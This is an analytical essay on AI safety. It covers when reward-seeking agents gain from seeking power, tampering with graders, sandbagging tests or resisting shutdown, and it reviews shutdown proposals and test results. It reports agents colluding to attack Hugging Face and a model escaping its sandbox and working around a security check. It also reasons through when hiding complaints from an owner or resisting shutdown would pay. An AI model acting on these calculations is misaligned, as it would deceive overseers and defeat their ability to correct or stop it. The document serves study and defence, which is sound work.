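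| Episode length | Honest work | Attempt that takes 20 hours | Attempt that takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 6 | 28.5 |
| 72 hours | 72 | 78 | 100.5 |
| 168 hours | 168 | 222 | 244.5 |

No episode length is therefore safe in itself. A developer who found week-long episodes acceptable with one model would have to check again with a faster one. Several copies working together could have the same effect. If four could divide the 20 hours of work evenly, they would finish in 5.

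The chance of success matters as much as the time the attempt takes. If p is that chance and m is how many times faster the agent earns points after succeeding, the threshold is s × pm/(pm − 1), as long as pm is greater than 1. For the 20-hour attempt, where m is 3, better security that cuts p from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the threshold from 60 hours to 120. If p falls to one in three, pm equals 1 and the attempt cannot raise the agent's expected score, however long the episode.

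A developer can also raise s. If every new permission takes effect only after a 24-hour wait, an attempt that used to take 5 hours takes 29, and the threshold rises from 15 hours to 87. This works only if the agent can't bypass the wait.

Small gains in power become worthwhile in much shorter episodes than large ones do. Suppose the shop agent could spend half an hour creating a second login that would let it earn 10% more, with a 99% chance that nobody notices. By the same formula, this is worthwhile in any episode longer than about six hours. An agent can therefore have many reasons to collect passwords even when the episode is too short for a takeover to be worthwhile.

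The incentive to seek power weakens as the episode goes on. In a week-long episode, the 20-hour attempt is no longer worth starting after hour 108, when only 60 hours remain (assuming the agent keeps the points it has already earned). An agent with a rolling 72-hour horizon always has more than 60 hours ahead of it, so the attempt stays worthwhile. MONA would remove the incentive by giving the early steps of the attempt no credit for what they earn later.

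### When the reward has a ceiling

The calculation assumes that the agent can always earn more reward. Many jobs instead give a single capped reward at the end, such as 1 for a finished database and 0 for a broken one. If the billing agent is already 95% sure of finishing the database, it can expect 0.95 from honest work. Seizing power increases its expected reward only if it raises the chance of finishing above 95%. An attempt with a 50% chance of success would cut its expected reward almost in half, even in an episode that lasted a year.

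Carlsmith contrasts a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one whose goal is to make between three and five by five o'clock today. The second can achieve more than 99% of its goal without doing anything destructive. But he adds that even a modest goal can lead a model to seek excessive resources in some circumstances. For example, a model that aims to be certain of an answer might use huge amounts of computing power to check it repeatedly.

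A long episode can give the agent time to tamper with the checks on its work. Suppose the billing agent finishes on day two with a 95% chance of passing, and could spend day three tampering with the final checks. If tampering guarantees a pass unless someone notices, it improves the agent's chances whenever the risk of being noticed is below 5%. Because tampering can add at most five percentage points, even a small risk of detection is a strong deterrent, but it doesn't deter an agent that expects to get away with it.

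The ceiling also doesn't deter an agent from seeking power when it expects to fail. If honest work has a 10% chance of success, seizing control of the grader is worthwhile if that has a 15% chance. If the task is impossible, any chance is an improvement. A developer might therefore see the same agent, with the same episode length, never seek power on ordinary jobs but do so often on the hardest ones.

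### Episodes shorter than any takeover

Carlsmith finds short episodes reassuring mainly because an AI can't gain some kinds of power within them. Suppose no AI system could take over, or seize control of its own reward process, for at least six months. A reward seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no incentive to attempt either or to help others do so. If it could earn reward by reporting evidence that other AI systems were planning a takeover, it would have a reason to report them. A schemer in the same position might work towards the takeover from the start.

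In the calculation, H is smaller than s, so the attempt can't finish in time to benefit the agent, whatever the odds or the reward. This argument is stronger than one based on the agent's chances because a developer doesn't have to know p or m, though they do need a reliable lower limit on s.

That limit may be very different for Carlsmith's two examples. A capable system could need months or years to take over the world, but only hours to gain control of one company's grading software. If so, a week-long episode removes the motive for world takeover but not for seizing the grading software, which may itself involve breaking into computers or deceiving people.

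Carlsmith warns that the argument gets weaker as episodes get longer, and that developers who want agents for long tasks may well train them on very long episodes. He adds that a long episode lets an agent behave like a schemer without caring about anything after it ends. The agent has a reason to hide what it wants while people can still stop it, just like an agent that gets an honest test on the first morning of a three-day job. In a week-long episode, the shop agent could behave perfectly from Monday to Wednesday so that the owner gives it access to the bank account on Thursday.

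A long episode might also give a reward seeker a reason to hide its abilities. Carlsmith expects a reward seeker to do its best on any task that people can check, because holding back loses reward. His example is asking a model to break into a test computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, which a schemer might pretend it can't do. But his claim assumes that the episode contains only that task. If the test came on the first day of a month-long job, an agent might deliberately fail it so it could use the same skill unwatched in week three.

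### Is one episode already enough?

One objection is that the limit makes little difference once a model understands how its training works. Suppose the shop agent trained in a simulator, where it could have locked the simulated owner out of the rating system and given itself top marks. It correctly predicted that raters outside the simulation would see this and mark it down, so it left the rating system alone, and training reinforced the reasoning behind that choice. In the real shop, the same reasoning favours locking the owner out, because the real owner decides the agent's reward.

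This agent looked trustworthy throughout training and then seized power at the first real opportunity, as people fear a schemer would. But it only ever sought reward in the current episode, and it didn't have to plan for its release.

Carlsmith accepts most of this, including that reward seekers will sometimes fake good behaviour to seize control of their reward. He replies that they are still much less dangerous than schemers, because honest tests can expose them and they gain nothing from sabotage that would only bring benefits after the episode. In his example, an agent that wants a good grade might write buggy code that impresses a supervisor who can't program, while a schemer might write code that secretly moves money out of the company. Weak supervision could miss both, but the schemer's code does far more harm.

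His reply is most convincing for short episodes, where the agent may not have time to seize anything. For a week-long job, the strength of his reply depends on how quickly an agent could gain control of its grading. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how quickly that could happen.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

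Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing answers. Many of the agents already believed their tasks had no solution.

The agents took less than four hours to work out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one investigator's short summary of the findings. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

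Because of this false belief, hundreds of agents spent days on more ambitious plans. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer graded other attempts. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, less than three days after the first message on the agents' main message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. By July 13, when the period under investigation ended, they had not found a general way past the check they imagined.

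Much of this fits the calculation for a capped reward. An agent with an impossible task expects to score nothing by honest work, so even a small chance of deceiving the scorer is worth pursuing. Power over computers and records was useful to all the agents, whatever their tasks.

Some of the behaviour doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own episode. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, to give the others information. Some arranged to send back what they learned about the scorer after their own runs had ended. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and an OpenAI researcher suggested that training on group tasks could explain this. Self-interest can explain some cases. Agents that had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have believed they were certain to fail, so they had little to lose, and other agents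 used this argument to recruit them.

We can't tell from the incident what effect episode length had, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with a shorter limit. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details about the training of the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that those agents made mistakes.

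A limit of a few hours might have stopped a single agent from getting far beyond the first cheat, but it might not have stopped the group. The messages stayed on the board when individual runs ended, and the new agents OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11 could pick up the work. When agents can pass messages between episodes like this, the s in the calculation is the time a new agent needs to join an attempt already under way.

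### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, involving a model in limited use inside the company. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It also kept going where earlier models had stopped.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posting the results. Earlier models had also tried to publish, but stopped when they met the restriction.

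In another test, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that it wasn't allowed to see. It tried to get them, and when a security check blocked it, it deliberately worked around the check. OpenAI says each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows an entire job and can interrupt it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

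In these examples, an agent took access without permission because the access helped with its job. An hour is also a very short time to find a way out. If s is one hour for a useful kind of access, only a very short episode would make that access worthless.

But the new model that OpenAI compared with older ones worked for longer and was also more persistent and probably more capable. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them better behaved. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from forgetting a rule rather than from calculating about reward. If so, it would get worse with longer episodes for reasons unrelated to when seeking power increases reward, and better memory might fix it without any change to the episode.

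### Changing only the deadline

Long business simulations would be a good way to separate these explanations. In Vending-Bench, for example, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Profits alone don't show whether the model would have sought less power in a shorter run. Researchers could test this by changing only the deadline.

Researchers could plant an opportunity that matches the earlier illustration. The model could spend 20 simulated hours trying to gain control of a supplier's accounts, with an even chance of success, and would earn three times as much afterwards if it succeeded. Researchers would truthfully tell the model that the reward becomes final after 24, 48, 72 or 168 hours, varying the time between runs. An agent that only maximises reward within the episode should ignore the opportunity at 24 and 48 hours, and take it at 72 and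 168.

If the agent also tried at 24 hours, it might want something after the deadline, or it might have a habit of collecting access whenever it can. If it never tried, it might have scruples, or it might suspect a test. The researchers could then cut the time needed from 20 hours to 5. If the agent began to take the opportunity in 24-hour runs but still not in 10-hour runs, its choice would depend on the length of the episode.

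## Why a one-episode agent may resist being stopped

A later deadline also gives an agent more to lose if someone stops it early. If the shop's owner switches the agent off on Tuesday because customers are complaining about its emails, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned between Tuesday and Friday, and its indifference to the following week doesn't reduce that loss. Once its reward is final on Friday evening, the agent loses nothing it cares about if the owner switches it off, or even deletes it.

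### What an interruption costs the agent

How much an agent loses by being stopped depends on how its reward arrives. Two hypothetical agents each have a 168-hour episode. One earns 1 point for every hour it works. The other gets a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its chance of success rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 as the work gets done. Neither agent earns anything more once someone stops it.

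| Hours into the episode | Loss at 1 point an hour | Loss with one reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 0.30 |
| 56 | 112 | 0.50 |
| 112 | 56 | 0.70 |
| 144 | 24 | 0.81 |
| Just before 168 | Almost 0 | 0.90 |

An agent that earns reward every hour has the most to lose from being stopped at the start of the task, and little to lose by the last day. If the agent instead gets a single reward at the end, it has the most to lose when it has almost finished. That may also be when the owner looks closely at the work and finds a reason to stop the agent.

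### When resistance pays

An agent can resist before anyone tells it to stop. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as two decisions by the agent, with a human's instruction in between. In a longer job, the first decision covers everything the agent did earlier, and the second is what it does now. By Thursday, the shop agent has had days to leave complaints out of its reports so that the owner never sees a reason to stop it.

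Let q be the chance that resistance works, S the reward it would save, and C the expected penalty that falls within the episode, including any time the agent wastes. Resisting pays when

q × S > C

Suppose q, the chance of getting away with resisting, is 0.2. If the expected penalty is 10 points, the hourly agent gains by resisting when that would save more than 50 points, which is the case for the first 118 hours. If the expected penalty is 0.1 for the agent with one final reward, that agent gains by resisting from hour 56 on, once its chance of succeeding at the task passes 0.5.

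It may be hard to penalize the agent with one final reward for resisting. It scores 0 if it lets the owner stop it, and unless scores can go below zero, it also scores 0 if it resists and fails. Resisting then can't lower its score, so even a small chance of success makes resisting worthwhile.

The owner has more to work with if the agent earns points by the hour, because a failed attempt could forfeit everything earned so far. After t hours, the agent would gain 168 − t points with probability q and lose t points with probability 1 − q. Resisting pays when

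q(168 − t) > (1 − q)t, which means t < 168q

With q at 0.2, the forfeit deters the agent after about 34 hours. It does nothing at the start of the week, when the agent has no points to forfeit.

The agent considers only penalties that fall within the episode. The prospect that the owner will discover its resistance the following Monday and retrain or delete it doesn't affect its decision on Tuesday. An agent that cared about next month might accept a two-hour pause to keep the owner's trust, but the one-episode agent doesn't need that trust after Friday, so it has one less reason to comply. However, it also has less reason to resist a permanent shutdown, because it can lose at most the rest of this week, while the longer-term agent would lose every later week as well.

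These calculations assume an agent that wants only reward. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to general claims that AI systems will resist shutdown, although some leading models have done so in artificial tests. He points out that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh its interest in staying on. This is a good reason not to assume that every model will resist, but it doesn't apply to a pure on-episode reward seeker, which has no goal of respecting people's wishes.

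### What BoMAI wants from its operator

BoMAI, the idealised agent in the sealed room, faces a strict version of this rule. If the operator opens the door, every remaining step scores 0. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI expects 0.8 points from each. If the operator opens the door after step 40, BoMAI loses the 48 points it expected from the remaining 60 steps.

BoMAI therefore has an incentive to keep the operator there, whatever the operator's reason for leaving. It can only print text, but it could promise its best answer in an hour, release a useful proof one line at a time, or insist that the fire alarm is faulty. None of this requires any interest in the outside world. The designers' reply to blackmail, that the operator can walk out and do nothing, depends on the operator being able to leave, which BoMAI has a reason to prevent. The episode's time limit restricts how long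 BoMAI can benefit from keeping the operator there.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* also describes a version in which two agents debate a yes-or-no question in the same room. Each agent normally gains by exposing the other's false claims. But both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so if one invents a reason for the operator to stay, the other has no incentive to expose it.

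The safety argument seems to hold as long as the remaining rewards are final before the door unlocks, even if they aren't zero. The computer could instead give BoMAI the reward it had expected to earn in the remaining steps, then open the door. BoMAI would then lose nothing when the operator left, and events outside would still not affect its reward.

### Paying the agent for the time it loses

This kind of compensation is called utility indifference. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a correction that always makes the expected utility of shutting down equal to that of staying on. If the owner stops the agent at hour 112, the hourly agent receives 56 points and the agent with one final reward receives 0.7. Resistance then saves the agent nothing, so S is zero and even a slight penalty deters it.

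On a week-long job, someone has to estimate what the agent would have earned. If the owner offers 0.7 but the agent knows it has a 0.9 chance of success, it still loses 0.2 if stopped. If the agent knows its work is going badly and its chance is 0.4, it gains 0.3 if stopped, so it has a reason to provoke the owner into switching it off. Using the agent's own estimate would avoid the disagreement but give it a reason to exaggerate its chances.

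A worse problem arises when the owner stops the agent for cheating. Suppose the shop agent is inventing sales and expects to score 0.9 if nobody intervenes. Giving it a score of 0.9 would teach it that inventing sales works. Giving it only the score honest work would have earned, perhaps 0.5, avoids this, but then the agent would gain 0.4 by preventing the owner from stopping it. Fully compensating the agent for being stopped therefore conflicts with ordinary training in the cases where the owner most needs to intervene.

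Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the off switch working. When Soares and colleagues set out the shutdown problem in 2015, they wanted an agent that tolerates being switched off. As Thorstad recounts, they also wanted it to avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's control as the system changes. A fully compensated agent might ignore a broken switch because fixing it would take time away from its job.

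### Keeping interruptions out of the lesson

Another approach is to keep training from teaching the agent to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proposed this in 2016 as "safe interruptibility". In their setup, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice with another action, such as waiting. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), pressing the button at step t interrupts the agent with probability θ(t), which approaches 1 over time, so the agent still gets to try its own actions early in training. The training method is safely interruptible if the agent eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

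Q-learning meets this standard if the agent explores enough, but a similar method, Sarsa, does not unless someone modifies it. They differ in how they value an action:

- **Q-learning:** the immediate reward, plus γ times the estimated value of the best next action
- **Sarsa:** the immediate reward, plus γ times the estimated value of the next action the agent actually takes

Suppose the shop agent can work through a monitored account, where the owner pauses it half the time, or an unmonitored one, where the owner never pauses it. With either account, the agent's best next action is worth 10 points and waiting is worth 2. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, Q-learning values both accounts at 10, because it uses the best next action even if the owner made the agent wait. Sarsa values the monitored account at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the unmonitored one at 10, so the agent learns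 to avoid the monitored account. The modified version of Sarsa uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption, so it values both accounts equally.

In a week-long job, this could work for a two-hour pause after which the agent carries on, but it doesn't automatically work for a stop that ends the job. If the training records show that the episode ended on Tuesday with no further reward, Q-learning has no next action to value, and the agent learns to avoid such endings. The developer could leave interrupted runs out of training, or add an estimate of the remaining reward up to Friday, much as the one-legged robot's training did at each cut-off.

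Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which credit actions with the reward that followed them. Agents tend to earn more reward in runs where they avoid interruption, so without a correction these methods can reinforce whatever helped them avoid it. But switching to Q-learning could make an agent more likely to act for the sake of later episodes. In Krueger and colleagues' take-or-give test, Q-learning sometimes learned to give up reward now to increase the next day's reward, while the simplest policy-gradient method almost never did.

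Safe interruptibility also limits only what the agent learns from being interrupted. An agent already pursuing Friday's reward can work out that being stopped on Tuesday would prevent it from getting that reward, even if nobody has interrupted it before.

### Treating a request to stop as information

An agent can take a request to stop as evidence that it is making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea in the off-switch game, where an agent wants to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide.

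Suppose the shop agent has an advertising plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of helping the owner by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming the owner by 10 points. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner can always tell whether the plan is good, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the owner allows the plan when it would help and stops it when it would harm.

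A real owner sometimes judges wrongly. If this happens with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Suppose that by Thursday the agent has watched the owner for days and is 95% sure its plan is good. Acting at once is then worth 9 and letting the owner decide is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the agent defers only if e is below 0.05. A long episode gives the agent more time to become confident, rightly or wrongly, and so to stop deferring.

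Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk but drops it when asked. He argues that an urgent request should similarly change what an AI system does, by warning it of a possible catastrophe and telling it what people want.

This argument works only if the agent cares about what the person wants, or at least about avoiding the harm. An on-episode reward seeker would use the request to revise its estimate of Friday's score. If the owner says the plan is driving away customers, the agent may conclude that it has little reward left to lose, or that it should hide the damage until after the grading. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a game in which the agent can block its own shutdown or cause it. The agent in that game also aims to satisfy human preferences, so the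 game doesn't describe an agent that only wants a high score.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. They would still have preferences between runs of the same length, so they could do useful work. Thornley's main example is a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips and can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

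| Choice | If it stops after step 1 | If it stops after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each run length, so it ignores the fact that resisting makes a long run more likely. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it never resists here.

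Having no preference between two runs differs from valuing them equally. If an agent valued a short run and a long run equally, adding one paperclip to the long run would make it prefer the long run. Thornley wants the lack of preference to remain after any such change. He compares it to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still chooses at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

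Suppose the shop agent with one final reward could spend an hour copying itself to another server, which would lower its chance of a successful week from 0.9 to 0.89. If the owner stops it today, it gets 0 whether or not it made the copy. If it runs until Friday, it does slightly better without the copy. A Thornley agent would therefore leave the owner free to stop it, while an ordinary reward seeker might make the copy to improve its chance of reaching Friday.

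Thornley discusses some exceptions, such as an agent that might build a paperclip factory on top of its only off button because that was the most convenient place. Having several ways to stop the agent would make such an accident less serious. New agents it creates might also resist, though exact copies would share its lack of preference. An agent might also treat surviving after it resists as evidence that it is powerful. If that led it to expect 10 paperclips in the longer run after resisting, allowing shutdown would no longer be better at both lengths. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

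Cullen and colleagues tested a training method for this proposal, which Thornley helped develop. In small grid worlds, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The method lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and hides its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random. On new grids, two kinds of simple agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where choosing two lengths equally often scores 1. A language model that picked from five written options scored 0.96.

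The simple agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the available coins than agents with ordinary training, and the language model collected all of them. But the researchers counted only the coins available in the run length the agent chose. Thorstad objects that this hides a large loss. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

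Thornley replies to a related worry by showing that his agents can still make long-term investments. They add up the value of a choice across all possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the agent in the billing job might stop after day one, two or three, and writing the test suite would change its score by −5, −5 or +15 respectively. These changes add up to +5, so it writes the tests. If the tests saved only 12 points on day three, the changes would be −5, −5 and +7, which add up to −3. The agent would then skip the tests even if it were almost certain to finish the job. Developers could reduce this loss by training it to give more weight to full-length runs.

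The training method may also extend the incentivized episode beyond a single run. Cullen and colleagues' simple agents went through series of 32 runs, and the length chosen in one run affected the rewards for later ones. With two possible lengths, the reward in run i is multiplied by 0.9^(a − (i − 1)/2), where a is the number of earlier runs in the series in which the agent chose that length. After a long first run, the reward for the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 if it is long and about 1.05 if it is short. If training credits a choice with its effects on later runs, the incentivized episode is the whole series, which for the shop agent could mean 32 weeks.

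### A shutdown timer

Developers could also give the agent a reason to stop at the end. One proposal penalises the agent for running past its deadline, with a penalty larger than all the other reward it could earn. An agent that maximises its total reward will then shut down on time, as long as it has a guaranteed way to do so. Nothing it does can change when the deadline arrives, so it has no shutdown button to protect or press. It also gains nothing by tampering with its own clock, because it might then stay on too long and incur the penalty.

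A timer doesn't make the agent accept being stopped earlier. Suppose an agent has ten minutes to fold laundry. It has no reason to start a takeover that would take a day. But if it could protect itself from interruption in two minutes, a fifth of its time, doing so would be worthwhile if it otherwise faced more than a 20% chance of being stopped at the start. If the shop agent needed five hours to protect itself, that would be only 3% of a 168-hour week, so a risk just above 3% would justify it. In a day-long episode, the risk would have to be above 21%.

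The agent may also never be completely sure that it has shut down, and might arrange for another program to make sure of it. A time limit on one agent also doesn't limit the others it deals with. A supplier could offer the shop agent lower prices this week in return for access to customer records next year, and an agent that cares only about what happens up to Friday wouldn't object.

### Seven days instead of one week

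If the week is split into seven separate day-long episodes, the agent has less to lose from being interrupted. At 1 point an hour, it can lose at most 24 points instead of 168. If resistance has a 20% chance of working, it saves at most 4.8 points on average, so an expected penalty of 5 points deters the agent at any hour. In the week-long episode, the expected penalty would have to exceed 33.6 points to do the same.

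The owner can also wait until the end of a day-long episode, when the agent loses nothing by being stopped. If a problem is discovered at a random time, the average wait is 12 hours, compared with 84 hours for a week-long episode. Twelve hours is still too long if the agent is emptying a bank account, so the owner would need a way to cut off its access immediately.

Better still, the agent could stop every evening by default and start again only if the owner approved. An agent that cared only about that day's reward would have no reason to influence the owner's decision. This works only if the agent's notes don't lead it to treat the whole week as one episode.

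With shorter episodes, the agent also has less reason to plan ahead, which is the usual drawback of myopia. With a new episode each morning, the billing agent would write its test suite only if the company rewarded the tests that day, before anyone knew how much trouble they would save.

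## What shutdown tests have found

The calculations about being stopped midway assume an agent that wants only reward. Researchers have also interrupted real language models mid-task. The models usually stop, at least when their instructions are clear. When a model keeps going, it is often hard to tell whether it is trying to finish the task, doubts the request or has misunderstood it.

### Palisade's maths problems

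The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. A model works through a list of maths problems, fetching each one by running a small program. Partway through, it is told that running the program again will start a script that shuts it down. Palisade counts the model as resisting if it manages to answer later problems anyway, for example by disabling the script.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported results for 13 models in 2026. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the researchers gave the instruction priority over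 all others. Palisade had tried similar wordings in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) and found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) argues that the models were mostly confused, because the user had asked for the maths problems to be solved and the shutdown would prevent that. In DeepMind's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the shutdown at once in 7% of 1,000 runs. When it was told in advance to comply, this rose to 84%. It reached 100% when the instruction also said that shutdown took priority and that the model should keep running the program. Gemini still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

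DeepMind's figure of 7% covers only the runs in which Gemini ran the program immediately. DeepMind counted any other response as a failure, even an attempt to save the answers first, so Gemini was not necessarily resisting the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Sometimes it took no action, apparently because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

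DeepMind concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. But an on-episode reward seeker doesn't need such a drive to resist shutdown, because it resists only to keep the reward for its current task. Gemini's stated reasoning was close to this in the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction: it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least not lose its progress. When DeepMind sent the shutdown request after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time, as an on-episode reward seeker would once its reward was final.

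A model that just tries to follow instructions would behave the same way, because it has no conflicting instruction once the task is done. Clearer instructions worked, which also fits this explanation better, although a reward seeker might obey them if it expected a grader to check.

One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" understates the problem. The commenter thinks the models do recognise that shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, but for now care more about explicit instructions. The commenter expects such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A second commenter thought that following instructions, plus a wish to finish this particular task, could explain everything the models did. Under either explanation, a model could resist shutdown in the middle of a task. Neither commenter had results from models trained on tasks of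 different lengths.

Thorstad adds that Palisade's test was a single task in which carrying on harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance that remained after explicit instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer that models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But the instructions still matter for an agent at work, because a shop owner may never think to tell it that a stop request takes priority over the week's sales target.

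### Stop requests in recorded work

In a larger study, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test how models respond to stop requests during ordinary software work. They cut off a record of an agent's work partway through, add a request to stop, and give the record to a model as if it had done the work so far. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the authorised operator. Postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task counts as non-compliance.

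The records came from three sources, 50 from each. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software. Terminal-Bench 2 has difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. SWE-chat contains real sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers planned 63,000 tests, using seven models and six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record.

Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate there was 8.5% and Kimi K3's was 3.9%. The other four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6) never exceeded 1.1% on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, and they always complied on SWE-chat.

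These percentages exclude replies that contained neither a decision nor further work, which were often blank or badly formatted. Counting every reply in which the model didn't choose to stop raises the figures to 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. Blank replies are still a problem for an owner who relies on the agent to stop itself, even though they aren't resistance.

The wording of the request made a difference, as these non-compliance rates show:

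| Reason given for stopping | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just "stop now" | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| A human overseer orders an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Another system has failed and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| The task is cancelled and nobody will use the work | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
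| The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Models resisted cancellation least often in all three sets. We'd expect this if they resist in order to finish a task that still counts, because finishing a cancelled task earns nothing. But the requests differ in other ways too, and in a smaller set of runs without signatures, models resisted the overseer's order less often than cancellation.

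### When the agent can't check who is asking

In those smaller runs, the same requests arrived as plain text, with no signature check or other way to verify them. Biyani and colleagues report that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's from 0% to 23.0%. Part of this increase arose because the researchers counted replies with neither a decision nor further work as non-compliant in these runs, but not in the main ones.

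A fairer comparison is the share of all replies in which the model didn't choose to stop. The last column of the table shows a different test, in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or database result that the agent read while working, so the agent should carry on.

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
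| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Every model except DeepSeek, six of the seven, still stopped less often when it couldn't check the request. When DeepSeek could check the request, one in five of its replies contained neither a decision nor a command, so it may have had trouble with the more complicated reply format.

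The models that most readily obeyed real stop requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. An agent that obeys any text telling it to stop won't resist shutdown, but a competitor could sabotage the shop agent by putting a stop request in an email. Some refusals are therefore reasonable caution, and a signature on real requests lets the agent be cautious while still obeying its owner.

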